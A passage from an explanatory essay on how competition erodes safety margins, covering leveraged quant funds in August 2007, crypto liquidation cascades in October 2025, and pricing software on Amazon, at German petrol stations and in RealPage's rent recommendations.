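times its original capital to get back to *L*. With a leverage of 2, the same 5 per cent fall would force a sale of only $10 million. Leverage that is two and a half times as high therefore makes the forced sale ten times as large, and other holders of the same assets bear part of the cost when prices drop.

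### Thinner profits at the quantitative funds

Quantitative hedge funds use computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A fund that holds equal amounts of both should be largely unaffected by moves in the overall market.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of this kind with US share prices since 1995. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. It earned 1.38 per cent a day in 1995, which no real fund could have achieved, because the simulation ignored trading costs and required daily trades in nearly 4,800 shares. The trend is more informative than the level, with the return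 falling to 0.13 per cent a day by 2007. Khandani and Lo attributed the decline to growing competition, better technology, changes in how exchanges worked and calmer markets.

They then calculated how much leverage a fund would have needed each year to match 1998's average return. They counted bought and shorted shares together, so a fund with $100 million of each and $100 million of capital has leverage of 2, the most that ordinary US margin rules allowed. Banks' and brokers' own trading desks could go higher.

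| | Average daily return at a leverage of 2 | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| **1998** | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| **2000** | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| **2003** | 0.21% | 5.5 |
| **2005** | 0.26% | 4.4 |
| **2006** | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| **2007 (to August)** | 0.13% | 9.0 |

The last column is inferred from a simulation, and nobody observed real funds borrowing these amounts. Instead of borrowing more, a fund could have accepted lower returns or looked for a new strategy. Calmer markets also made higher leverage look safer than it was. The strategy's daily return typically varied by 0.84 percentage points in 1998 and 0.52 in 2006. At a leverage of 8, the 2006 figure becomes about 2.1, so a fund that had kept its returns level would have been taking more than twice the risk it took in 1998, even by this optimistic measure.

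### Three days in August 2007

On Tuesday 7 August 2007, quantitative funds began to lose money at a rate that was practically impossible under their models, and the simulated strategy lost money too.

| August 2007 | Return at a leverage of 2 | Return at a leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuesday 7** | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| **Wednesday 8** | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| **Thursday 9** | −2.86% | −11.43% |
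| **Friday 10** | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund with a leverage of 8 that started Tuesday with $100 million would have had about $75 million by Thursday evening. It would have recovered to about $93 million on Friday if it had kept its leverage, but to only $84 million if it had halved its positions before Friday. Many real funds cut their positions. This was prudent for each fund, but it deepened the losses of the others and left the funds that cut with less to gain from the rebound.

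Khandani and Lo's explanation is that one or more large funds had to close their positions quickly. To do this, a fund sells the shares it owns, which lowers their prices, and buys back the shares it has shorted, which raises theirs. Another fund with the same positions loses on both sides. It may then reach its own borrowing limit and close its positions too, which hurts a third fund. Many funds held similar positions because they had studied the same historical data, often with the same commercial software.

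The quality of the models hardly matters in this account. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy of buying every share with an odd identification number and shorting every share with an even one. The strategy has no economic logic, but if one large fund abandoned it quickly, all the other funds using it would lose money.

The pattern of losses fits this explanation well. The American stock market rose on 7 and 8 August, so a general fall cannot explain the losses on the first two days. The Friday rebound suggests that the selling itself had moved prices, rather than bad news about the companies. Khandani and Lo suspected that the first seller had lost money on mortgage investments and sold shares because they were easiest to sell, but they could not rule out a manager who had decided to be cautious. Their follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), used data on individual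 trades to date the main sell-off to the morning of Monday 6 August, and found that market makers temporarily withdrew, starting on the 8th.

The role of leverage is less certain. The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at funds that traded bonds. Lower borrowing may explain this, but Khandani and Lo gave two other possible reasons, that fewer firms then traded both bonds and shares and that less money followed such share strategies. A crowded strategy can produce a cascade even if no fund has increased its leverage.

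### Whether competition made the funds borrow more

Khandani and Lo saw the managers as being in much the same position as the two brokers. If all funds agreed to reduce leverage, each could gain by breaking the agreement, so Khandani and Lo predicted that competition would lead managers and their lenders into an "arms race" for better returns. They gave no example of a fund that lost its investors because it kept its leverage low. Managers also usually receive a share of the profits, which gives them a reason to borrow more even without rivals.

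Competition probably did reduce what the strategy earned. Whether lower earnings led to higher leverage depends on whether investors insisted on the old returns, and on whether they knew how managers were producing them. Khandani and Lo left open what investors knew, but wrote that if managers, investors and lenders all understood and accepted the risk, the losses were just a cost of doing business. That leaves out the other shareholders who lost money because of the forced sales.

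### How a crypto exchange closes positions

Much cryptocurrency trading uses perpetual futures, which are bets on a coin's price with no end date. Marziano (2026) explains in *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help* that a perpetual is an entry in the exchange's ledger and that one side's gains are the other side's losses. The exchange can therefore pay the winners in full only if the losers have enough money.

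*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the maximum leverage on crypto exchanges as 125 times, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share index futures in Chicago. Some exchanges went as high as 1,001 times, according to The Wire China's *Made in China, Banned in China*. At that level, a price move of 0.1 per cent against the trader wipes out their stake.

To limit losses, a crypto exchange's software closes a customer's position as soon as the collateral runs short. An ordinary broker may give the customer hours or even days to find more, as ThePrint noted. Immediate closure takes away time that customers value, but it protects the exchange's other customers, because many traders are anonymous and the exchange has little hope of collecting a debt from them later.

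In one of Chitra's examples, a trader deposits $1,000 and bets $10,000 that a coin will rise. The exchange plans to close the position once the price has fallen by 9 per cent, when the trader still has $100 left. If the price drops so quickly that the exchange's software can't sell until it is down 12 per cent, the loss is $1,200, which is $200 more than the trader deposited.

An insurance fund normally covers such gaps. If it runs out, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, closing winning traders' positions on terms that make up the shortfall. In the example, a trader who had bet on a fall might receive $1,000 instead of $1,200. Most exchanges multiply each trader's percentage profit by their leverage and close the positions with the highest scores first, a formula that the exchange BitMEX introduced in 2016. A trader with a 20 per cent profit and a leverage of 10 would score 2 and lose the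 position before a trader with a 50 per cent profit and a leverage of 2, who would score 1.

This can hurt careful traders as well as gamblers. Someone who owns a coin may bet that its price will fall only to protect against losses. If the exchange closes that bet during a crash, the owner still holds the falling coin but has lost the protection.

### The crash of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices fell steeply within about half an hour. At a leverage of 100, a trader's position is 100 times the money they put up, so a fall of around 1 per cent is enough for the exchange to close it by selling. These sales push the price down further, which forces the exchange to close positions with a leverage of 50, then 20 and lower. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reported that the amount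 of bitcoin on offer near the best price shrank by more than 90 per cent on major exchanges as market makers pulled back. Unlike stock exchanges, crypto markets had no general circuit breaker to interrupt the selling.

It is unclear how much of the fall the forced sales caused. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) used trade records to estimate how often one liquidation led to another and found "subcritical branching," meaning each one triggered fewer than one more on average. Such a chain amplifies a shock but eventually dies out. If each liquidation triggered an average of 0.5 more, the total would be twice the number the news alone caused. The study classed the crash as a response to outside news, but noted that this label was based on price patterns and did not establish the cause.

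Problems at Binance, the largest crypto exchange, made things worse for its customers. According to the Bank for International Settlements paper *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries*, an outage prevented some investors from closing their positions. Three tokens that customers used as collateral also lost much of their value on Binance. One of them, USDe, which is meant to be worth a dollar, fell to 65 cents there but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance's software valued collateral at the exchange's own prices, so it closed positions that would have survived at other exchanges' prices. Customers reportedly lost $600 million through the three tokens, and Binance announced $283 million in compensation. Relying on its own prices looks more like a design mistake than a response to rivals, since Binance would have lost little business by checking prices elsewhere.

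### How much the exchanges closed

The usual estimate is that exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in about a day. Galaxy, a crypto finance company, put the total at more than $17 billion, including $10.08 billion on Hyperliquid, $4.58 billion on Bybit and $2.31 billion on Binance. These figures measure the size of the positions, so the traders' own stakes were smaller. BIS therefore probably exaggerated what crypto traders lost when it described the $19 billion as losses and compared it with the $20 billion lost in the 2021 collapse of the investment firm Archegos.

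However, $19 billion is almost certainly too low a figure for liquidated positions. BIS called it a lower bound because some exchanges report only one or two liquidations a second, however many take place. Hyperliquid published complete data and accounted for half of the reported total, though it had only 5 per cent of open positions before the crash. Its co-founder Jeff Yan suggested that other exchanges' figures could be a hundred times too small in some conditions, according to The Block's *Hyperliquid founder criticizes CEXs for underreporting liquidation data after market wipeout* (2025). Yan was criticising competitors, and the error can't have been a hundredfold over the whole day, because Binance's total alone would then exceed all open positions in the market.

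Galaxy's figures give a rough sense of scale, with those open positions falling overnight from $207.6 billion to $146.1 billion, a drop of about $62 billion. That drop includes voluntary sales and the effect of lower prices, and it misses liquidated positions that other traders took over. Outsiders are unlikely to produce a much better total from public data because, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) points out, Binance no longer publishes its files of individual liquidations for any date.

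The evidence on winning traders is firmer, at least for Hyperliquid. Chitra found that the exchange used auto-deleveraging to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, and *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counted $2.047 billion for the day. Chitra also estimated that winners gave up $45.0 million to $51.7 million more than Hyperliquid needed to cover the shortfall. Tikta reported in a newsletter that Yan told critics the closures had earned users hundreds of millions of dollars. Chitra and Yan could both be right, because a trader whose bet on a fall was closed near the bottom may have made a good profit and still have paid more than a fair share of other people's losses.

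### Whether rivalry set the leverage limits

DL News described intense competition among decentralised exchanges, which run on blockchains, and listed free tokens, faster trading and leverage as high as 1,000 times among their attractions. But no exchange appears to have said that it wanted a lower leverage limit and kept a high one for fear of losing customers. Loke's *What Is October 10th?* reports that Star Xu, the head of the exchange OKX, blamed Binance's "irresponsible marketing campaigns" for turning an ordinary fall into a catastrophe. Xu runs a rival exchange, and his remark concerned marketing, not leverage limits.

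Exchanges might have allowed high leverage even without rivals. They earn fees on trading, and auto-deleveraging lets them pass extreme losses to winning customers. Chitra calls this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because others will bear part of the cost. In the theoretical model of *Competition among Exchanges* (Santos and Scheinkman, 2001), competing exchanges demand the right amount of collateral when they can observe how creditworthy their traders are, and a monopolist would demand less. When exchanges cannot observe this, competition can lead to higher or lower standards, depending on how costly default is. Crypto exchanges often don't know who their customers are, so the model gives no clear prediction for them. Forced sales on one exchange also lower prices on others, whose customers have no influence over the first exchange's leverage limits.

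The BIS paper contains better evidence of competitive pressure at Celsius, a crypto lender. Celsius set its interest rates on deposits to outdo competitors, even though it was paying depositors more than it earned on their money. It went bankrupt in July 2022 with a shortfall of more than a billion dollars. Competition was only part of the cause, as bad investments and weak controls also contributed.

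By the end of November 2025, after the crash, Hyperliquid had lost nearly half of its open positions, and some traders blamed its treatment of winners. Binance's open positions had recovered, although Chitra's comparison suggested that Binance had overused auto-deleveraging far more. Customers could examine Hyperliquid's published records but could not do the same at Binance, so Hyperliquid's openness may have lost it business.

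### What happened when a regulator capped leverage

Several large exchanges tightened their limits after October 2025, but only for some coins, according to FTI Consulting. The exchanges also gave less credit for risky collateral and announced plans to use prices from more than one exchange. FTI Consulting doubted that the restraint would last, because somebody will offer leverage as long as traders are willing to pay for it.

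A binding cap in a different market is a better test. In October 2010, the CFTC limited small American currency traders to leverage of 50 to 1. *Can Leverage Constraints Help Investors?*, an earlier study by Heimer, used European traders as a comparison group because the American rule did not apply to them. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2018) found that the cap reduced trading volume by 23 per cent and the losses of high-leverage traders by 40 per cent. Brokers' spreads did not change relative to the comparison group, so the cap did not make trading more expensive.

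The fall in volume also indicates how much pressure a cautious broker would have faced. Customers wanted more leverage than the cap allowed, and a broker that imposed the limit alone would probably have lost even more business, because its customers could have moved to a competitor. However, the cap reduced brokers' operating capital by 25 per cent, so many would presumably have voted against it. It mainly protected customers from their own bets, and the study did not measure whether it prevented cascades. Even at a leverage of 50, a trader loses the whole stake after a 2 per cent fall. A national cap on crypto leverage would be harder to enforce than the currency rule, since traders can easily use an exchange in another country.

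## Pricing software in online shops, petrol stations and rented housing

A leverage cap protects customers from something that brokers compete to sell them, whereas shoppers, motorists and tenants usually gain when sellers compete, because competition narrows price margins. Pricing software has sometimes cost them money, but mostly by weakening competition, so these cases partly contradict the idea that competition removes what people value. However, competition may have helped to end the older practice of having a person check each price before customers saw it.

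### A book about flies for $23 million

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes how a researcher in his laboratory tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, in 2011. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

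Eisen watched the page and worked out the rules behind the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook's price on one day is *b*, its price on the next day is

0.9983 × 1.270589 × *b* ≈ 1.2684*b*.

The price therefore rose by about 27 per cent a day, and after *t* days it was *b* × 1.2684<sup>*t*</sup>. At that rate, a book that starts at $100 passes $23 million on the 52nd day. Prices grow without limit whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. If profnath had undercut by 25 per cent, the product would have been about 0.95, and both prices would have fallen toward zero.

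Eisen thought that profnath owned a copy and wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. He suspected that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if it received an order, so it had to charge more than profnath. Each pricing rule made sense on its own, but the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed.

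Competition gives sellers a reason to automate their prices, since a rival can undercut them at any hour. Bordeebook had received more than 125,000 customer ratings in a year, and a business of that size can hardly have a person approve every price change. But neither seller's software had what Eisen called a "sanity check," even though a simple maximum price would not have slowed repricing or lost any sales. The omission looks like carelessness, much like the unconnected limits at Knight Capital. It did little harm, because anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy for $35.54.

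### Goods for a penny

A fault that pushed prices down rather than up cost more. On 12 December 2014, between 7 and 8 pm, sellers on Amazon's British site who used a program called RepricerExpress found their goods on sale for as little as 1p. The program adjusts sellers' prices to keep them competitive, and its makers advertised it as "risk free and safe in every way." According to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), one video games retailer had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59. Another seller lost its entire stock in under two hours.

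Amazon cancelled most of the orders and charged sellers no fees on the cancelled ones. It told sellers whose goods had already shipped to ask the software company for compensation.

Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) blamed a self-reinforcing loop in which the software kept lowering prices. That would be the reverse of what happened to the fly book, but it isn't certain. If two programs each undercut the other by 1 per cent once per round, a £20 item needs about 380 rounds to reach a penny, or one round every nine or ten seconds for an hour. Bigger cuts would reach a penny sooner, and so would a fault that sent out the wrong price. RepricerExpress accepted that its software was at fault, but Channel 4 News reported three days later that the cause was still unclear.

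The sellers who had trusted the program bore most of the cost, while some of their customers got a bargain. Having a person check prices would mainly have protected the seller's own money, not other people, so the check was hardly a safety margin. Each seller had good reason to keep it whatever its rivals did. The sellers were all exposed at once because they relied on the same supplier.

### Price wars and resets on Amazon

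These accidents were rare. Repricing software on Amazon usually lowers prices, at least at first. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, by the economist Leon Musolff, compared prices before and after sellers began using repricing tools. A seller that adopted one cut its prices by 16.93 per cent, and the market price of the product fell by 9.67 per cent.

The sellers are in a similar position to the two brokers. Each gains by undercutting the others, but they all earn less than if they had held back. Their customers save what the sellers lose, so few people would want a regulator to stop the undercutting.

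The companies that make repricing tools offered sellers a way to escape price wars. Their tools could "reset" a price by raising it at regular intervals in the hope that competitors would follow. Suppose two sellers each pay £10 for a toy, and one uses a program that charges a penny less than its cheapest rival. Undercutting has brought both prices close to £10. During the night, the other seller's program raises its price to £15. The undercutting program then moves to £14.99, because it follows a rival's price up as well as down. The next day the price war starts again from the higher level. The sellers have made no agreement, and the one with the undercutting program may not know that its rival resets. The same kind of undercutting rule had led profnath to ask millions for a textbook.

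Musolff found that resetting worked when a product had fewer than six serious competitors, with market prices eventually rising by 11.4 per cent. A price of £100 that fell by 9.67 per cent in the price war and then rose by 11.4 per cent would end at £100.63. This comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different groups of products, but it suggests that resets can undo roughly all of the price war's benefit to buyers. In the model that fitted the data best, the average price over a whole cycle equals the price a monopolist would charge. However, resetting was still relatively rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool. The study's evidence suggests that most buyers on Amazon were still gaining from the software.

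In an article for the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stricter competition law, Fisher (2025) argued that the lower prices are short-lived. Fisher reasoned that firms market these tools as a way to raise revenue, and that no tool could be profitable if it always lowered prices. This does not quite follow, because a tool can raise profits for the first seller to use it, by winning customers from the others, and still leave all the sellers worse off once the others copy it.

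*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) modelled learning programs that set both prices and bids for sponsored listings. Where shoppers find it hard to search, such programs can settle on prices below the competitive level. If sellers all bid less for the best position on the page, each spends less on advertising and can charge less. Price data from Amazon fitted this prediction. Weaker competition can evidently help or harm buyers, depending on what the firms are competing over.

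### How quick responses discourage price cuts

Resets are a deliberate attempt to raise prices, but fast repricing can have a similar effect by itself. Suppose two shops each buy kettles for £12 and sell 50 a week at £20, earning £400 each. If one cuts its price to £18 and the other takes a week to notice, the first sells all 100 kettles that week and earns £600. If the second shop's software matches the cut within minutes, the first still sells only 50 and earns £300, so it does better to leave its price at £20.

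MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue from this kind of effect that algorithms can raise prices even where no firms collude, and that a single firm with superior software can start the process. A slower rival that expects an instant response has little to gain from a low price. Because the firms make no agreement, antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors, can't solve the problem. If MacKay and Weinstein are right, customers lost the accidental protection of slow reactions when software became faster, much as market makers lost the time they needed to correct their prices. However, speed intensified competition in the stock market, while in the shops it removes the reason to start competing on price.

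### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

A pricing program may also learn on its own that high prices are profitable. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulated market with two firms, each using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The programs had no instructions to collude, no prior knowledge of the market and no way to exchange messages.

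Each program chooses among 15 prices and remembers only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation and each price it might choose, the program keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the profit it will earn from then on, so its table has 3,375 entries. After each sale it updates one of them:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best *Q* in the new situation).

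Here *α* sets how much weight new experience gets, and *δ* sets how much future profits count. With *α* = 0.15 and *δ* = 0.95, suppose the old estimate is 100, the latest profit is 6 and the highest estimate for the new situation is 102. The new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (6 + 96.9), or about 100.4. At first the program mostly picks prices at random, to fill in the table. Over time it experiments less and picks the price with the highest estimate more often.

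The researchers measured the result on a scale where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 100 per cent is the profit of a perfect cartel. Across all the settings they tried, the programs scored between 70 and 90 per cent. Their prices were nearly always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since badly trained programs might fail to undercut a rival even when doing so would be profitable. To distinguish the two, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. In a typical case, both firms had been charging 1.78 for something that cost 1. In the next period, the other program cut its price by about 13 per cent, and the two then returned gradually to the old price, usually within five to seven periods. Economists call this response a punishment.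 The forced cut reduced the first firm's long-run profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After some small cuts, both prices dropped below the level of the cut itself before recovering, which price matching alone would not explain.

The collusion weakened when the researchers removed the conditions that punishment requires. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, priced almost competitively, as did programs that gave little weight to the future. With more firms, profits fell to 64 per cent of the scale for three and 56 per cent for four, still far above the competitive level.

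The simulations' main weakness as evidence about real shops is how long the programs took to settle on prices. In one setting, they needed 850,000 periods on average. That would take about 19 months for a firm that changed its price once a minute, and more than a century for a petrol station that changed it 20 times a day. A real firm would also lose money while its software tried prices at random. But the simulated prices began to rise much earlier, and a developer could train a program on past sales or in a simulation before using it. Language models are already trained, and in experiments some of them have also settled on high prices.

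### German petrol stations

Germany has unusually good data for studying pricing software in a real market. Since 2013, petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public office almost immediately, so drivers, researchers and rival stations can all see them. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted a product supplied by a2i Systems. Stations might turn to an outside developer, the paper explains, because petrol prices may change several times a day and a specialist can probably write a better pricing rule than a station could.

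Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to petrol stations' price margins. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, gave figures from the published version in a summary, also in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

| Stations | Change in price margin |
|---|---|
| **All stations that adopted the software** | About 15% higher |
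| **Adopters with no local competitor** | No increase |
| **Markets of two or three stations, some adopting** | No increase |
| **Markets of two or three stations, all adopting** | Almost 40% higher |

For a station that had been earning 10 cents a litre, these increases would be about 1.5 cents on average and nearly 4 cents where every local station adopted the software.

The most informative comparison is with stations that had no competitor, where the software did not raise price margins. Better demand prediction alone should have helped those stations too, so the increase elsewhere probably came from a change in how the stations competed. In markets where all the stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles both the punishments in the simulation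 and ordinary price matching, and a driver who saw two stations cut their prices within minutes of each other would probably call it competition.

### How the researchers identified the software

Nobody outside the companies had a list of the stations that used the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) gave this as a key reason why nobody had shown a link between pricing software and higher prices before, and they inferred adoption from the stations' behaviour instead. For each station, they looked for the week of the sharpest change in four measures:

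- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these came within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017, when the software was coming onto the market.

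The method can misclassify individual stations, because a new manager or new hand-written rules could also make a station change its prices more often and respond faster. The count also depends on the details of the method, since an earlier draft classed about 30 per cent of stations as adopters. Random mistakes would normally make the effect look smaller than it is, because they put some stations in the wrong comparison group. A bigger worry is that the stations that changed their pricing in 2017 might have been about to raise their price margins anyway.

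To deal with this, the researchers used the behaviour of each station's brand. If many other stations of the same brand adopted the software at about the same time, headquarters had probably supported it, perhaps by paying part of the cost, and that support would not depend on conditions at any one station. But a brand that introduced the software might also have told its stations to aim for higher profits, and the method could not separate the two effects. The study therefore gives good evidence that something changed in 2017 and weakened competition where all the local stations took part, but the evidence that learning software was the cause is more circumstantial. Clark and Ershov also wrote that they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

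Clark and Ershov also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software supplier. If the stations did, the supplier could have acted as the hub of a cartel, receiving data from all of them and coordinating their prices. If the stations used different programs, each may have reached high prices independently, which is usually legal. Clark and Ershov therefore suggested that competition authorities take a census of who uses which software.

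### RealPage and apartment rents

In the American rental market, many competing landlords used the same supplier, RealPage, a Texas software company that recommends rents for individual flats in large apartment buildings. By the spring of 2023, tenants and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits against it. The US Justice Department and eight states also sued in August 2024, and later added several of the country's largest landlords as defendants.

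According to the government's complaint, landlords gave RealPage private data that they would not normally show a competitor, including the rents that tenants had actually agreed to pay and how many flats would soon be empty. RealPage pooled the data and used them to recommend rents to all of these landlords. Accepting a recommendation was easier than refusing it. Landlords could have the software accept recommendations automatically if the change in rent stayed within set limits. An employee who wanted to charge a different rent had to give a reason, and if RealPage's adviser disagreed, the matter could go to a more senior manager.

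Amazon sellers stopped reviewing prices because it took too long. Landlords using RealPage still had staff who could review prices, but the software's design allegedly discouraged them from using their own judgement. An employee with three empty flats has a good reason to lower the rent, and a tenant benefits if the employee can do so. The complaint quoted RealPage as promising to help landlords avoid "the race to the bottom in down markets", which for tenants means a fall in rents.

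RealPage denied helping landlords collude. It said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and often did, that the software also recommended lower rents when flats were empty, and that a housing shortage had caused the high rents. A shortage does raise rents, but it doesn't rule out coordination.

Price recommendations may lead to higher prices even when sellers are free to reject them. *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* reports a laboratory experiment in which people acted as three competing sellers and received non-binding advice on prices. The sellers took the recommendations into account. Prices were lower when the program recommended only mild punishment for undercutting. When it recommended a strategy from which no seller could gain by deviating, outcomes varied more widely, and some were more collusive. Landlords could therefore reject many recommendations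 and still charge higher rents, but the experiment does not show that they did.

The best-known estimates for the rental market come from the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, who compared buildings that used pricing software with others in the same area. Buildings with the software raised rents faster when demand was strong and cut them more when it was weak, which supports RealPage's claim that the software responds to the market. But rents were higher where more landlords used the software, including in buildings without it. Calder-Wang and Kim tested two explanations: that each landlord maximised its own profit, or that users of the software priced as a group. The second fitted the data better, and under it coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in the buildings concerned.

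The estimate depends on assumptions about how willing tenants are to move to another building. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers used a different calculation and estimated $70 a month. Neither figure shows an agreement between particular landlords, but both agree with the German study on the direction of the effect.

### The settlement and the state laws

The Justice Department and RealPage filed a proposed settlement in November 2025, which required a judge's approval after a period for public comment. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing and would pay no fine. The proposed terms mainly dealt with the pooled data and the pressure to accept recommendations:

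- **Recommendations.** The software may not use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent.
- **Training.** RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for areas smaller than a state.
- **Features.** RealPage must remove or redesign features that limit price decreases or bring competitors' prices into line.
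- **Supervision.** A monitor appointed by the court checks that RealPage complies.

Landlords also settled with tenants. Twenty-six companies agreed in October 2025 to pay a total of more than $141 million to end their part in a class action.

New York and California passed laws in the same month that restrict pricing software in different ways. New York's law, in force since December 2025, bans landlords from setting rents with software that collects data from two or more landlords and recommends terms. It covers both public and private data. RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that it violated free speech. California's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to every industry. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and also bans pressuring another business to adopt the price that such an algorithm recommends. A landlord who freely follows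 the advice of a program that uses only public rents might comply with California's law but break New York's.

The source of the data has mattered in court too. Clark and Ershov mention a case against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. A federal appeals court rejected it in 2025, noting that the software did not share confidential information among the hotels.

A ban on pooling private data should help if landlords relied on pooling to coordinate. It would have made no difference in Calvano and colleagues' simulation, where each program saw only the other's posted prices, or at German petrol stations, where prices are public by law. New York's law goes further, but a landlord could still write its own program to track rivals' advertisements, and several such programs might raise rents without a common supplier. The proposed settlement therefore addresses the government's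 allegations against RealPage much better than it addresses pricing software in general.

Clark and Ershov suggest another remedy, testing pricing programs in simulations before firms use them. A regulator could simulate a rival's price cut and see whether the program responds with a punishment. But a program that competes normally also cuts its price when a rival does, so the test could wrongly condemn it. It would be more suspicious if a program cut its price well below the rival's and then raised it back to the old level, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did after small cuts. Even that test could miss programs that raise prices only when they interact with each other.

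### Germany's limit on price rises

Germany limited petrol price changes without regulating the pricing software. Since 1 April 2026, petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can cut them at any time. The federal government introduced the rule after the Iran war pushed up fuel prices. In its notice *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*, it said the rule was meant to provide transparency and reliability for drivers, and that prices had previously changed up to 22 times a day on average.

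Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. They calculated each margin by subtracting taxes and the wholesale price of fuel from the pump price. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, or roughly €3 on a 50-litre tank. They found no clear effect for diesel.

The rule made prices easier to follow. Before it, they typically went up and down seven or eight times a day. Afterwards they peaked once, just after noon, and were lowest from about 7 in the morning until noon. Drivers with flexible schedules knew when to fill up, but those who had to buy in the afternoon paid more.

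A rule that lets petrol stations raise prices only at noon can lead to higher prices, because a station that cuts its price cannot reverse the cut until the next noon. If a rival matches the cut, both earn less for the rest of the day, so each has a reason to delay cutting. A station that is unsure of the afternoon's demand may also start high at noon, since it can lower its price later but not raise it. The stations also know when their rivals will raise prices, which makes it easier to coordinate prices without an agreement.

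The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The rule applied to every German station at once, leaving none for comparison. Easter fell within the two weeks after the change, and the war was disrupting fuel markets throughout. Still, petrol margins had moved by only about 2 cents either way in the two weeks before the change, then jumped immediately and stayed several cents higher. Diesel margins had been swinging too widely beforehand for the rule's effect on them to be clear. The data end in mid-April, so it is also unknown whether the increase lasted.

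Many stations broke the limit. According to Newswav's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule*, an analysis of official data found that 2,995 of 15,240 stations had raised prices outside the permitted time by 11 May, around 17,000 times in all. The analysis left out an hour around noon, so slightly early or late reports do not explain the breaches.

Later assessments were also unfavourable. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reported that the government's first evaluation found that stations now changed prices only six or seven times a day, but that fuel had probably not become cheaper. In September, when the upper house of parliament was discussing the rule, ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that the hoped-for lower prices had not come. The Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026),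 published on 4 December, reported that most participants at an economics ministry meeting wanted to abolish the rule.

Austria has had a similar limit on price rises since 2011, and Jung and colleagues describe the research there as inconclusive, with no clear effect on average prices. Austria also publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations, whereas Germany publishes them all, so an Austrian station has to stay cheap for drivers to find it. The Austrian version may work better for that reason, but the improvement would come from the extra competition, not from the limit on price rises.

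### Which losses competition caused

Competition put real pressure on Amazon sellers to use pricing software. When a seller adopted a repricing tool, the market price fell by nearly 10 per cent, so a rival that still set its prices by hand had to follow or lose sales. That pressure probably explains why people stopped looking at individual prices, but not why the software had no sensible upper and lower limits, which would have cost sellers almost nothing.

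Petrol stations and landlords were under much less pressure to adopt the software to survive competition. A station's price margin did not rise if it adopted the software and its only rival did not, and landlords without the software could charge more when others used it. Firms in that position benefit when their rivals stop competing, and their customers pay higher prices.

Firms' support for a uniform rule therefore can't be read in the same way as hockey players' votes for helmets. The players are asking for protection that each of them wants, but sellers who favour a rule that slows price changes may be asking for protection from each other's discounts. To prevent another penny sale, a regulator could require pricing software to have price limits that a seller sets in advance, while leaving sellers free to undercut one another as often as they like.

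## How competing ad exchanges abandoned the second-price auction

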